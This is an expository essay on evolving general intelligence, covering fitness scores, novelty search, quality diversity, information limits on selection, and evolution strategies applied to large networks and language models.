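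EQU outputs a 1 wherever two input strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for it had 19 instructions. An organism earned the reward only if all 32 bits were right, and only once in its life.

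| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they each produced about 21.5 million different genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward. They also failed even though harmless intermediates could survive in them, as in the other populations.

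The middle row covers 36 choices of which functions to leave unrewarded, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in at least one population under every choice, so no particular simpler function was essential, and the drop from 46% to 34% could be chance (p = 0.08). The parents of the first organisms to compute EQU could already compute four to eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven. A designer therefore seems to need many intermediate rewards, but not a specific set of them.

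In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed most closely, EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues undid that mutation in the first EQU organism, it could no longer compute EQU. A program that kept only offspring at least as fit as their parents would have blocked this path.

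Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by rewarding the right building blocks. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates, and that their experiment shows what happens without them. This is convincing as a point about biology, but less encouraging for anyone who wants to evolve general intelligence. Every logic function can be built from NAND, so a designer can list simpler functions in advance, but nobody has a comparable list for general intelligence.

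### Combining scores from many tasks

One substitute for such a list is to score agents on many tasks. Easier tasks provide intermediate rewards, and an agent gains less from fitting the quirks of one task when it is also scored on others. The ranking of agents then depends on how the program combines their scores. In the invented example below, tasks 1 to 5 run from simplest to most complex, and each score lies between 0 and 1. The simplicity weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. The last column shows how many tasks an agent passes, starting from task 1, before it first scores below 0.5.

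| Agent | Scores on tasks 1 to 5 | Average | Worst | Weighted by simplicity | Passed in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex-task specialist | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Half-formed generalist | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 3 |
| Simple-task specialist | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Uniformly poor agent | 0.25 on every task | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 |

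The complex-task specialist has the higher average score. If its offspring take over the population, the program loses the generalist, whose descendants might have improved on all five tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, warns of the same problem in AI competitions, where an agent can win on average score with tricks that work on only some tasks.

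An average can also hide specialisation completely. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, compare two imaginary agents that each solve 62.5% of 24 items. One fails every item in a whole subject area, while the other solves the easy items reliably and fails mostly on hard ones. The items are grouped into six tasks, and the agent with the gap has the more even scores across them, so comparing evenness doesn't reveal the specialisation either.

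Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that, if tasks are equally likely, an agent with limited resources gains most by covering all the easy tasks before using any resources on hard ones. A fitness score averaged over enough tasks should therefore favour generality among finished designs, but evolution has to select among designs that are still unfinished.

Scoring by the worst result stops an agent from offsetting failure on one task with success on others, but in the table it selects the uniformly poor agent. Early in a run, almost all agents are also likely to score zero on at least one task, which gives them the same fitness score. This matters less when the tasks are close variations on one another, as in the study of communicating agents that gave the worst of 20 trials nine-tenths of the weight.

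Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took weighting by simplicity to its logical end. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is a world, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that world. K(μ) is the world's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every world that a computer could simulate and in which V is at most 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves a world's weight. The worlds can't all be weighted equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter gave simpler worlds more weight because people generally consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

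The agent starts without knowing which world it is in, so it has to find out from its observations and rewards. Every simple world that rewards turning right has a mirror image, about equally simple, that rewards turning left, so Agent E would gain nothing overall. Legg and Hutter point out that a crude learner, which keeps a table of which actions earned reward after each observation, outranks the chess computer Deep Blue, because Deep Blue fails in even the simplest worlds that aren't chess. Rewarding learning in this way is an advantage over a score on five known tasks, which an agent may be able to handle without learning anything.

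However, the measure has serious problems as a fitness score. No program can compute K exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a 2011 paper that proposes a more practical version, calls the original unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The ranking also depends on which machine, in effect which programming language, defines the length of a program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this makes the measure entirely subjective. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all worlds have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Like the simple-task specialist in the table, a learner that masters simple worlds and fails in all the others could outrank one that has begun to cope with all of them.

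Complexity also differs from difficulty. Legg and Hutter note that a very complex world is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues base their definition on difficulty instead: an agent is fully general if it solves all tasks up to a given level. Having agents pass tasks in order of difficulty turns this definition into a fitness score, which selects the half-formed generalist in the table. This requires ordering the tasks first, either by features such as the amount of memory they need or by how many agents solve each one. The second method suits evolution because the population provides the measure, but the measure then shifts as the population changes. A fixed order can also fail. In the POET experiments, raising the difficulty step by step towards a chosen terrain did not work for the hardest targets.

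### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

All these scores assume that higher fitness leads towards better designs. In cases of deception, it leads away from them. To address this, Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) removed the goal from the score. Their algorithm, novelty search, rewards agents for doing something no earlier agent has done.

1. The designer chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up.
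2. The program runs each agent and records its description, x.
3. It compares x with the descriptions of the current population and of an archive of past agents. The novelty score is the average distance to the n most similar ones: ρ(x) = (1/n) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest.
4. It breeds from the agents with the highest scores, and adds an agent to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.
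5. It checks whether any agent has happened to reach the goal, and stops if one has.

The archive discourages the search from repeating behaviours it has already found. Suppose the goal is a robot that walks. Falling over in a new way earns a reward at first, but once the search has exhausted the ways of falling, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

Lehman and Stanley tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. It had six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. Dead ends led close to the goal, so a robot could earn a good fitness score by getting stuck in one. The fitness version scored robots by how close to the goal they finished, and the novelty version scored them by how much their finishing positions differed from those of other robots. Both used NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections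 over the generations. A third version selected parents at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, against 56,334 for fitness-based search. In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also did better at evolving two-legged walkers. Over 50 runs, the best walkers it found averaged 4.0 metres, against 2.9 for selection by distance, and the best overall reached 13.7 metres, against 6.8.

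The open maze shows that the method works badly when there are many easy ways to be different. With two walls gone, a robot could finish somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, so novelty no longer required skill at getting round walls. A long description of behaviour is not a problem in itself, since performance in the closed maze hardly changed when Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gives 400 numbers. A rich simulated world would have far more easy ways to be different than an open maze. An agent with a pile of stones, for example, could produce new arrangements forever without getting better at anything.

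The method also depends on the designer knowing what to record. In a maze, the right thing to record is the finishing position. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the fitness value instead, so that robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded.

Success in these experiments meant reaching one goal in one maze. Nobody tested the evolved robots in another maze, so they could all have been specialised solutions. The novelty search results are good evidence that a fitness score can fail to reward the intermediate steps towards a known goal. They are much weaker evidence that rewarding novelty leads to general behaviour, though other researchers have since used novelty search to evolve networks that learn.

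### Minimal criteria and quality diversity

One way to shrink a large behaviour space is a minimal criterion, a condition that an agent must meet to breed, however novel its behaviour is. In the open maze, the program could breed only robots that stay inside the maze. Lehman and Stanley suggest that natural evolution works partly like this. Organisms can live in almost any way as long as they reproduce, and a new way of living often succeeds because it avoids competition. The condition has to be easy enough for some agents in the first generations to meet. It can exclude pointless behaviour, but it doesn't guide the search among the behaviours that remain.

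Quality-diversity methods use fitness again, but only to compare agents that behave alike. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the designer picks a few features of behaviour and divides each into ranges to form a grid. The program keeps the best agent it has found in each cell and draws parents from the whole grid. It replaces an agent only when it finds a better one for the same cell, so it may keep a mediocre agent in one cell while discarding a good one from another. With suitable features, all four agents in the table of scores could survive, and the whole search wouldn't depend on one way of combining tasks.

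These methods run into the same limit as novelty search. Dividing two features into ten ranges each gives 100 cells, while six features give a million, so the designer still has to decide in advance which few differences matter. The methods produce a collection of agents, each the best of its kind, and most may be specialists. For evolving general intelligence, the collection is probably most useful as a store of stepping stones. There seems to be a trade-off between exploring and refining. In a repeat of the maze experiment that Lehman and Stanley describe, novelty alone reached the goal soonest, while novelty combined with fitness produced more exact solutions.

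### Persistence as a measure of success

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) goes further in criticising fixed objectives, arguing that any score covers only situations its designer has thought of. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities, usually because nobody can list what might happen. Before the wheel was invented, for example, nobody could have estimated the chance that it would be. Lehman and colleagues consider the ability to succeed in unforeseen situations, or at least to fail gracefully, an essential part of general intelligence.

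Varying the training worlds does not solve this problem, in their view, because the designer still chooses what varies. Training agents to learn may not solve it either. An agent that has practised every kind of task in a fixed collection only has to work out which kind it is facing and apply a solution it already has, instead of learning a really new one. Strong selection can make the problem worse, because agents gain by relying on the designer's assumptions. For example, a robot scored on separate short runs might save a second each time by wearing out its motors.

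Natural evolution has no list of situations. Lehman and colleagues describe each lineage as a bet on how to survive, and explain the robustness of organisms by four conditions:

- Lineages must persist through long stretches of time, with no final date after which failure stops counting. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years and still died out.
- Evolution keeps producing new and varied bets.
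- Each species' adaptations create situations that other species have never met.
- Genomes can change any part of an organism, including the way it learns.

The surviving lineages have therefore come through many unplanned changes, and their descendants sometimes cope with very different conditions. For example, in the late 1980s, ships carried zebra mussels from Europe to North America's Great Lakes, where the mussels spread rapidly and displaced native species.

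The paper's examples of AI failures date from early 2025 or before. Lehman and colleagues call such failures a moving target and accept that training on very broad data lets language models handle many open-ended situations. But the argument about selection does not depend on those examples.

A stronger objection is that persistence also rewards simple, hardy organisms. Zebra mussels survive in new lakes without any understanding of them. The coelacanth, the paper's illustration of persistence, is a fish whose lineage has lasted 400 million years. Toads get by with a rule as simple as snapping at small moving things and avoiding large ones. Simulated worlds show the same tendency. Programs in Tierra shrank, and Avida populations that could earn a reward only for EQU tended to evolve smaller genomes and shorter generations.

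The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the most complex organisms became more complex over time without any general pressure towards complexity. In his view, life began close to the minimum complexity that a living cell needs, so random change could go much further towards complexity than towards simplicity. Lehman and Stanley cite this view with some sympathy but call it controversial. If Gould was right, selecting for persistence does little to favour intelligence, and a simulated world that does so could go for a very long time without producing anything more complex than the equivalent of bacteria.

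Survival is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because some lineages survive by luck. If 1,000 lineages each have a 50% chance of surviving each of ten disasters, about one will survive all ten.

The Knightian argument gives good reason to think that fixed scores miss a kind of robustness which long survival can select for, but weaker reason to think that long survival selects for intelligence. Survival would select for intelligence only if the world regularly changed in ways that toughness, rapid breeding and simple rules couldn't handle. Rivals that adapt within their own lifetimes might provide such changes, because a fixed rule that beats them at first may later stop working.

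## How much the search learns from each evaluation

Even a perfectly designed fitness score gives the search only one number per evaluation, and producing that number can take a lot of computation. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) evolved networks of more than 4 million weights to play Atari games. An evaluation could last 20,000 frames, and the network chose an action every four frames, so it ran up to 5,000 times. Each run took at least one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 8 million operations. A full-length evaluation therefore took at least 40 billion operations, and the program kept only the final score.

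### Bits per selection

If a program tests N agents and keeps only the best, there are N possible outcomes, so the choice conveys at most log₂ N bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With 1,000 agents, the limit is about 10 bits, and in the Atari example the tests would take up to 40 trillion operations. Testing ten times as many agents raises the limit by only 3.3 bits.

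Keeping more parents conveys more information. In the 2025 experiment on energy costs, the top 15 of 150 agents became parents. There are about 2⁶⁷ ways to pick 15 agents from 150, so each selection conveyed at most 67 bits, or less than half a bit per evaluation. Dividing a population into parents and rejects can't convey more than one bit per agent, whatever the split, and it conveys less if luck affects the scores.

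Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating the slope for gradient descent, extracts far more information from each run. It works backwards through the layers from the error at the network's output, calculating how the error would change with each weight. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that leaving out this step saves about two-thirds of the computation per episode. By that estimate, using backpropagation on a network with 4 million weights takes about three times as much computation as running the network alone, and it produces 4 million derivatives.

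Many of those 4 million derivatives overlap, and all of them depend on the data in that run, so they provide fewer than 4 million independent facts. Backpropagation also needs the calculation from the weights to the score to be differentiable, and in an Atari game or a typical simulated world it isn't. Reinforcement learning partly gets around this by using backpropagation to find how each weight affects the probability of the chosen actions, then multiplying by the reward that followed. The resulting estimate is noisy, but it uses the network's internal structure, which a simple evolutionary algorithm doesn't use.

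### Speed limits on natural selection

Population geneticists have similarly studied how fast selection can put information into a genome. In 1961 Motoo Kimura put the maximum at one bit per generation, for a population that doubles and then loses half its members. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) connects this to J. B. S. Haldane's older measure of the number of deaths that selection needs to spread one variant through a population. Haldane's measure equals Kimura's gain in information, but not when organisms recombine their genes.

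In 1999, the physicist David MacKay modelled how much recombination could speed up evolution. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) describes his model and disputes it. In the model, a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about one bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √G bits with recombination.

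If a genome has 100 million sites set at random, it has 50 million good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000, which is half the square root of the number of sites. The fitter half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations more, or 4,000 extra good sites. Mating then shuffles the sites and restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain a similar amount. Without mating, the survivors soon become copies of a few good genomes, and further progress depends on new mutations.

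Worden's main objection is that contributions to real fitness don't add like this. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes fails, so the enzymes' contributions multiply. Worden's own limit, first published in 1995, is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per mating pair, so four offspring would allow one bit and eight would allow two. The limit applies only to information that shows in the body or behaviour.

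Worden's limit seems too strict as a general law, although the objection to additive fitness is convincing. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) measured information by how far selection shifts the outcome of evolution away from what mutation and chance would produce. They proved that the gain per generation is at most kNC bits, where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. A population comes near this limit only when selection is weak, as it can be when many sites each have a small effect. Under the strongest selection, where a single genome out of N leaves all the descendants, the gain drops to log₂ N bits. Hledík and colleagues argue that Kimura and Worden got such tight limits because their models left out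 chance.

Even at this bound, the search gains little from each evaluation. If a program breeds from the better half of its agents, C is 1, so the search gains at most one bit per evaluation without mating and two bits with mating.

Many neuroevolution programs use mutation alone. This is a disadvantage in large populations, where two useful mutations that arise in different lineages compete instead of combining. *Substitution load revisited* gives the rate at which useful mutations take over an asexual population in this situation as 2s ln(Ns)/ln²(s/U) per generation, where N is the population size, s is the advantage from each mutation, and U is the rate at which useful mutations arise. If s is 1% and U is one in 100,000 births, a population of a million completes one takeover every 260 generations, and a population of a billion completes one every 150.

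Mutation erodes the information a population holds, and recombination also affects how much the population can keep. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagined a prisoner who sends a message by breeding flies, and asked how long the message could be. If u is the chance that a site mutates, the limit is on the order of (log N)/u bits without recombination and 1/u² bits with it. At one mutation per 1,000 sites, Watkins's formula with recombination gives about 115,000 bits, though a population can keep an exact copy of only about 690 bits. Like MacKay, Watkins assumed that sites contribute independently, and the model lets a child draw each site from anyone in the parent generation. Neural networks fit these assumptions poorly, because the effect of one weight depends on the others. In the first example, Agent G inherited its weights from the two best parents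 and scored zero.

### Estimating a slope from random changes

An evolution strategy, the method that trained POET's walkers, gets more out of each score than a program that only sorts agents into parents and rejects. In the version with paired perturbations, each step goes as follows:

1. The program draws n random lists, ε₁ to εₙ. Each list has d numbers, one per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
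2. For each list, it runs two agents. One has weights θ + σεᵢ and the other θ − σεᵢ, where θ is the current list of weights and σ sets the size of the change.
3. It calculates g = (1/(2nσ)) Σ [F(θ + σεᵢ) − F(θ − σεᵢ)] εᵢ, where F is fitness and the sum runs over all n lists.
4. It moves the weights to θ + αg, where α is the step size.

The list counts positively in the sum if adding it raises the score and subtracting it lowers the score, and negatively if the reverse happens. Pairing also cancels whatever the two scores have in common.

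To see how close g comes to the true gradient, ∇F, we assume σ is small enough that the landscape is approximately linear. The difference between the two scores is then 2σ(εᵢ·∇F), so g is the average of (εᵢ·∇F)εᵢ. We rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along the first one, and choose units in which its length is 1. We write aᵢ for the first number in list i and bᵢ for any other number in it.

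Along the gradient, g is the average of aᵢ², which is close to 1. Along each other axis, g is the average of aᵢbᵢ. This is zero in the long run, but over n lists it has a variance of 1/n. There are d − 1 such axes, so the sideways part of g has a squared length of about (d − 1)/n. The cosine of the angle between g and the gradient is therefore about

1/√(1 + (d − 1)/n),

which is close to √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d.

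| Weights that affect the score (d) | Pairs (n) | Cosine | Angle from the true gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1,000 | 0.016 | 89.1° |
| 4 million | 100,000 | 0.16 | 81° |
| 4 million | 4 million | 0.71 | 45° |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 17° |

With 4 million weights and 1,000 pairs (2,000 evaluations), the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient. A step of length 1 moves 0.016 along the gradient and nearly 1 in random directions.

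Such steps can still add up to progress, because their sideways parts point in different directions and tend to cancel, while the useful parts accumulate. As long as the slope hardly changes, ten steps with 1,000 pairs each are about as good as one step with 10,000. But on a curved landscape, the sideways movement makes the solution worse before it cancels, so the steps have to be small. Salimans and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for general non-smooth problems, the number of steps grows in proportion to d.

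### When only a few directions matter

The calculation assumes that every weight can affect the score independently. Suppose instead that the score depends on only 100 directions in the space of 4 million weights. The search still moves randomly in the other directions, but those movements don't affect the score. Within the 100 directions that matter, 1,000 pairs give a cosine of 0.95, as in the last row of the table. The program doesn't need to identify these directions.

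Salimans and colleagues give the simple example of a linear model that predicts one number from a list of inputs. Feeding the model each input twice doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder, and an evolution strategy behaves as before once the noise and step size are reduced to match. In their Atari experiments, larger networks did slightly better on average than smaller ones.

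The effective dimension is therefore the number that matters, and it depends on the task and the starting network as well as the number of weights. Nobody knows the effective dimension of a search for general intelligence. It should be higher for a skill that needs many separate parts than for one that needs a single reflex, which is another reason to expect narrow solutions first.

### Evolution against reinforcement learning in 2017

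Until 2017, most researchers regarded evolution as too weak for large networks. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI then tested an evolution strategy with paired perturbations on simulated robots and 51 Atari games. On one machine with 18 processor cores, the strategy took about 11 hours to teach a three-dimensional humanoid to walk. On 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total, it took 10 minutes, while reinforcement learning needed about a day. Total computation rose only from about 198 to 240 core-hours, so the speedup came from running evaluations in parallel. Each processor had the random seeds the others were using, so they had to exchange only scores.

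Evolution trained for an hour on each Atari game, using 720 cores. It scored higher than the published one-day results of A3C, a reinforcement learning method, on 23 games and lower on 28. It used between 3 and 10 times as much game experience as A3C, but about the same amount of computation because it skipped backpropagation. On six simpler robot tasks, it needed between 0.3 times (for a swimmer) and 7.9 times (for a two-legged walker) as much experience to match TRPO, another reinforcement learning method.

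A penalty of less than tenfold looks surprisingly small given the table of cosines. One reason is probably that the tasks had a low effective dimension. Another is that reinforcement learning also has to estimate the gradient. It has to work out which of many actions led to the reward, and in its simplest form the noise in its estimate grows with the length of the episode. The noise in an evolution strategy's estimate doesn't, because one random change to the weights applies throughout the episode. When Salimans and colleagues made the agent choose actions up to four times as often in Pong, it learned about as fast as before.

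Such and colleagues, at Uber AI Labs, used a plain genetic algorithm with a population of about 1,000. It used no recombination and did not estimate the slope. They compared its results on 13 Atari games with published results for other methods, including DQN, which learns to predict the reward each action will bring.

| Method | Frames per game | Training time | Games with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
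| DQN | 200 million | 7–10 days | 3 |
| A3C | 1 billion | about 4 days | 4 |
| Evolution strategy | 1 billion | about 1 hour on 720 cores | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1 billion | about 1 hour on 720 cores, or 4 hours on one desktop | 3 |

The genetic algorithm did this with very little information from selection. The final network depends on the random numbers and on which agent became the parent in each generation, and picking one parent from 1,000 provides at most 10 bits. The runs lasted 348 to 1,834 generations, so selection contributed at most about 3,500 to 18,000 bits to a network of 4 million weights. Such and colleagues used this to store each network as a list of random seeds, which took up 8,000 to 50,000 times less space than the weights.

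So little information can be enough because some of the games turned out to be easy. Such and colleagues also tried random search, which generates random networks and keeps the best, without any evolution. It beat DQN on 3 games, the evolution strategy on 3 and A3C on 6. In Frostbite, where the player has to build an igloo by jumping between ice floes, a random network scored 3,620, against an average of 797 for DQN. The same network had a median score of 3,170 over 200 further trials, so the first score wasn't just luck. If one random network in 1,000 can play a game well, finding it takes only about 10 bits of information.

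On humanoid walking, a harder control problem, however, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and did slightly worse. These experiments show that evolution can handle networks with millions of weights when good solutions are common or when few directions matter, but they aren't evidence that networks with general abilities are common among random ones.

### Evolution strategies for language models

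In 2025 several groups applied the method to language models that gradient descent had already trained. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 perturbations per step. The task, Countdown, is to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a model can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared the results with those of PPO and of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rates several answers to the same question against one another. Every method used the same number of training examples.

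| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (better of two settings) | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each model but used the same settings throughout for the evolution strategy. In most cases, the evolution strategy matched the final accuracy of the reinforcement learning methods with less than a fifth as many examples.

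If all 7 billion weights mattered independently, 30 perturbations would give a cosine of about 0.00007, and 1,000 steps combined would give only about 0.002. The method could hardly have worked unless the effective dimension was far lower. Qiu and colleagues suggest a low effective dimension as a possible explanation but didn't test it.

In a second experiment, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes learned to output a few nonsensical symbols unless it was also penalized strongly enough for drifting from the original model. This never happened with the evolution strategy in their runs, even without a penalty. They think this is because the evolution strategy rewards a whole neighbourhood of similar networks, so an exploit that works for only one set of weights gains little. That would not protect against exploits that many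 similar networks can carry out, such as a simulated creature falling over.

Larger populations were impractical at first because graphics processors are fast when many agents share the same weights and slow when each agent has its own. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) solved this with a method called EGGROLL. Changing each weight independently in a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 takes 16.8 million random numbers per agent. EGGROLL instead multiplies a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so each agent needs only 8,192. Each change is very restricted, but the sum of many can alter the grid in any way. All the agents share the calculation with the unchanged weights, and each adds its own correction, which takes little compute. For models with a billion parameters and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster.

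Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune RWKV-7, a family of pretrained language models. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35%, against 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter version for 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems. On HMMT, a harder contest, it rose only from 11% to 13%.

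Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, halved the number of evaluations per perturbation by comparing each agent with the average of the others instead of with a mirror-image partner. With the same running time, this version outperformed EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and did significantly worse in none. They also calculated that in a layer 4,096 units wide, the restricted perturbations add about 0.1% to the sampling variance.

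For evolving intelligence from scratch, the more relevant experiment is a smaller one by Sarkar and colleagues. They trained a language model from random weights to predict text one character at a time, with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. The model had six layers, each 256 units wide, and used only small whole numbers, which make backpropagation difficult. With the largest population, its error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a conventional network of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. However, the evolved model took about 180 times as many hours of processor time, and with a population of 2 its error was much higher.

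Evolution can therefore train a language model from random weights, but this took a population of a million, compared with 30 for the pretrained model. The two populations belong to different tasks and models, so their ratio doesn't measure the value of pretraining. The contrast is still what the theory predicts, because a pretrained model already has most of the skills a puzzle needs and the search has to make only a few broad adjustments, while a random network has to acquire those skills first. Predicting text also suits evolution because the score improves a little with every character the network predicts better, whereas an agent in a simulated world may get a single score for its whole life.

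Evolution strategies on large networks also resemble gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues proved that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters d grows, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient. The search then follows the local slope and can get stuck where gradient descent would. In a maze that Such and colleagues built to be deceptive, novelty search found the goal, but their evolution strategy, their reward-driven genetic algorithm and two reinforcement learning methods all got stuck.

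### Luck and repeated trials

All these figures are worse when luck affects the score. Suppose 1,000 agents are equally good, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 50 points. The best score will be about 160 points above the average, and the search will learn nothing useful by picking the winner. Such and colleagues guarded against this by running the top 10 agents in each generation for 30 more games apiece before choosing which one to copy unchanged. This added 300 evaluations to the roughly 1,000 in each generation.

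Averaging over m trials divides the standard deviation by √m. If two agents differ by 10 points in true ability, each needs 200 trials before that difference is twice the standard deviation of its estimate. If they differ by 5 points, each needs 800. Telling agents apart therefore takes more trials as a population improves, because the remaining agents tend to be closer in ability.

An evolution strategy can run new perturbations instead of repeating old ones, because luck averages out over the whole sum. But if luck makes the paired differences vary r times as much as the perturbations do, the search still needs 1 + r² times as many pairs to get the same cosine, or ten times as many when r is 3.

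A designer can remove some of the luck by giving every agent the same random seeds. Qiu and colleagues did something similar by having the model always pick its most probable next word. But a lineage can adapt to fixed seeds, so a search for general agents has to keep varying the worlds, and an agent that happens to draw easy worlds will look better than it is.

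## What a genome can express and what mutation can find

Each evaluation gives a search little information, so how long the search takes depends heavily on how much information a solution requires. The genome format partly determines that amount. Finding a good genome takes about 10 bits if one in a thousand genomes is good, and about 40 bits if one in a trillion is.

A format's expressiveness is the range of behaviours or algorithms its genomes can describe. In the first example, each genome had three weights, and no setting of those weights could produce an agent that remembers what it has eaten. A designer can make memory possible by adding feedback connections, and learning possible by adding rules that change the weights during the agent's life. But these additions usually create many more useless genomes than useful ones.

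Suppose a behaviour takes five particular instructions in a particular order. In a language of 10 instructions, one five-instruction program in 100,000 produces it. If a designer adds 90 instructions that the behaviour doesn't need, only one in 10 billion does. But if one of the new instructions had the same effect as all five, programs that produce the behaviour would become more common.

A format can therefore succeed or fail in three separate ways:

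- *Existence:* does any genome in the format encode a solution?
- *Frequency:* how large a share of all genomes are solutions?
- *Path:* does a series of small mutations lead to a solution, and would selection accept each of them?

It is easy to choose a kind of genome that can express a solution. Tierra's machine code can express any computation, and so can a large enough network with feedback. But Stanley (2004) warns in *Efficient Evolution of Neural Networks through Complexification* that evolution may fail to find a network that solves a task even when one exists. Random search did well on some Atari games because solutions to them are common among the possible networks. General solutions are probably far too rare for that, so finding one would depend on a path of intermediate genomes that evolution can follow.

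### Simple functions that evolution cannot reach

In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published a theory of evolvability that makes the question about paths precise. In his model, an organism receives n true-or-false inputs, such as whether it is dark, and responds yes or no. An ideal function gives the best response in every case. The organism's performance is the share of cases in which it matches the ideal minus the share in which it doesn't, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

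In each generation, the organism produces a limited set of mutants, and selection estimates the performance of each from a limited number of trials. If any mutants do clearly better than the organism, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that does about as well replaces it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, without needing too many generations, mutants or trials. Their numbers may grow like a power of n, such as n³, but not exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

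Valiant proved that "all of these" functions, which output yes when every input on some list is true, are evolvable if all combinations of inputs are equally likely. He also proved that parity functions, which output yes when an odd number of the listed inputs are true, are not evolvable. In the table below, the ideal list is x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the organism applies the right rule but possibly to the wrong list.

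| Organism's list | Performance, "all of these" | Performance, parity |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.75 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₄ | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.75 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.875 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 1 |

Each row differs from the one above by one added or removed input. For "all of these", every change raises performance, even when the organism first adds the irrelevant x₄. For parity, performance stays at zero until the list is exactly right, because two different parity functions agree in exactly half of all cases.

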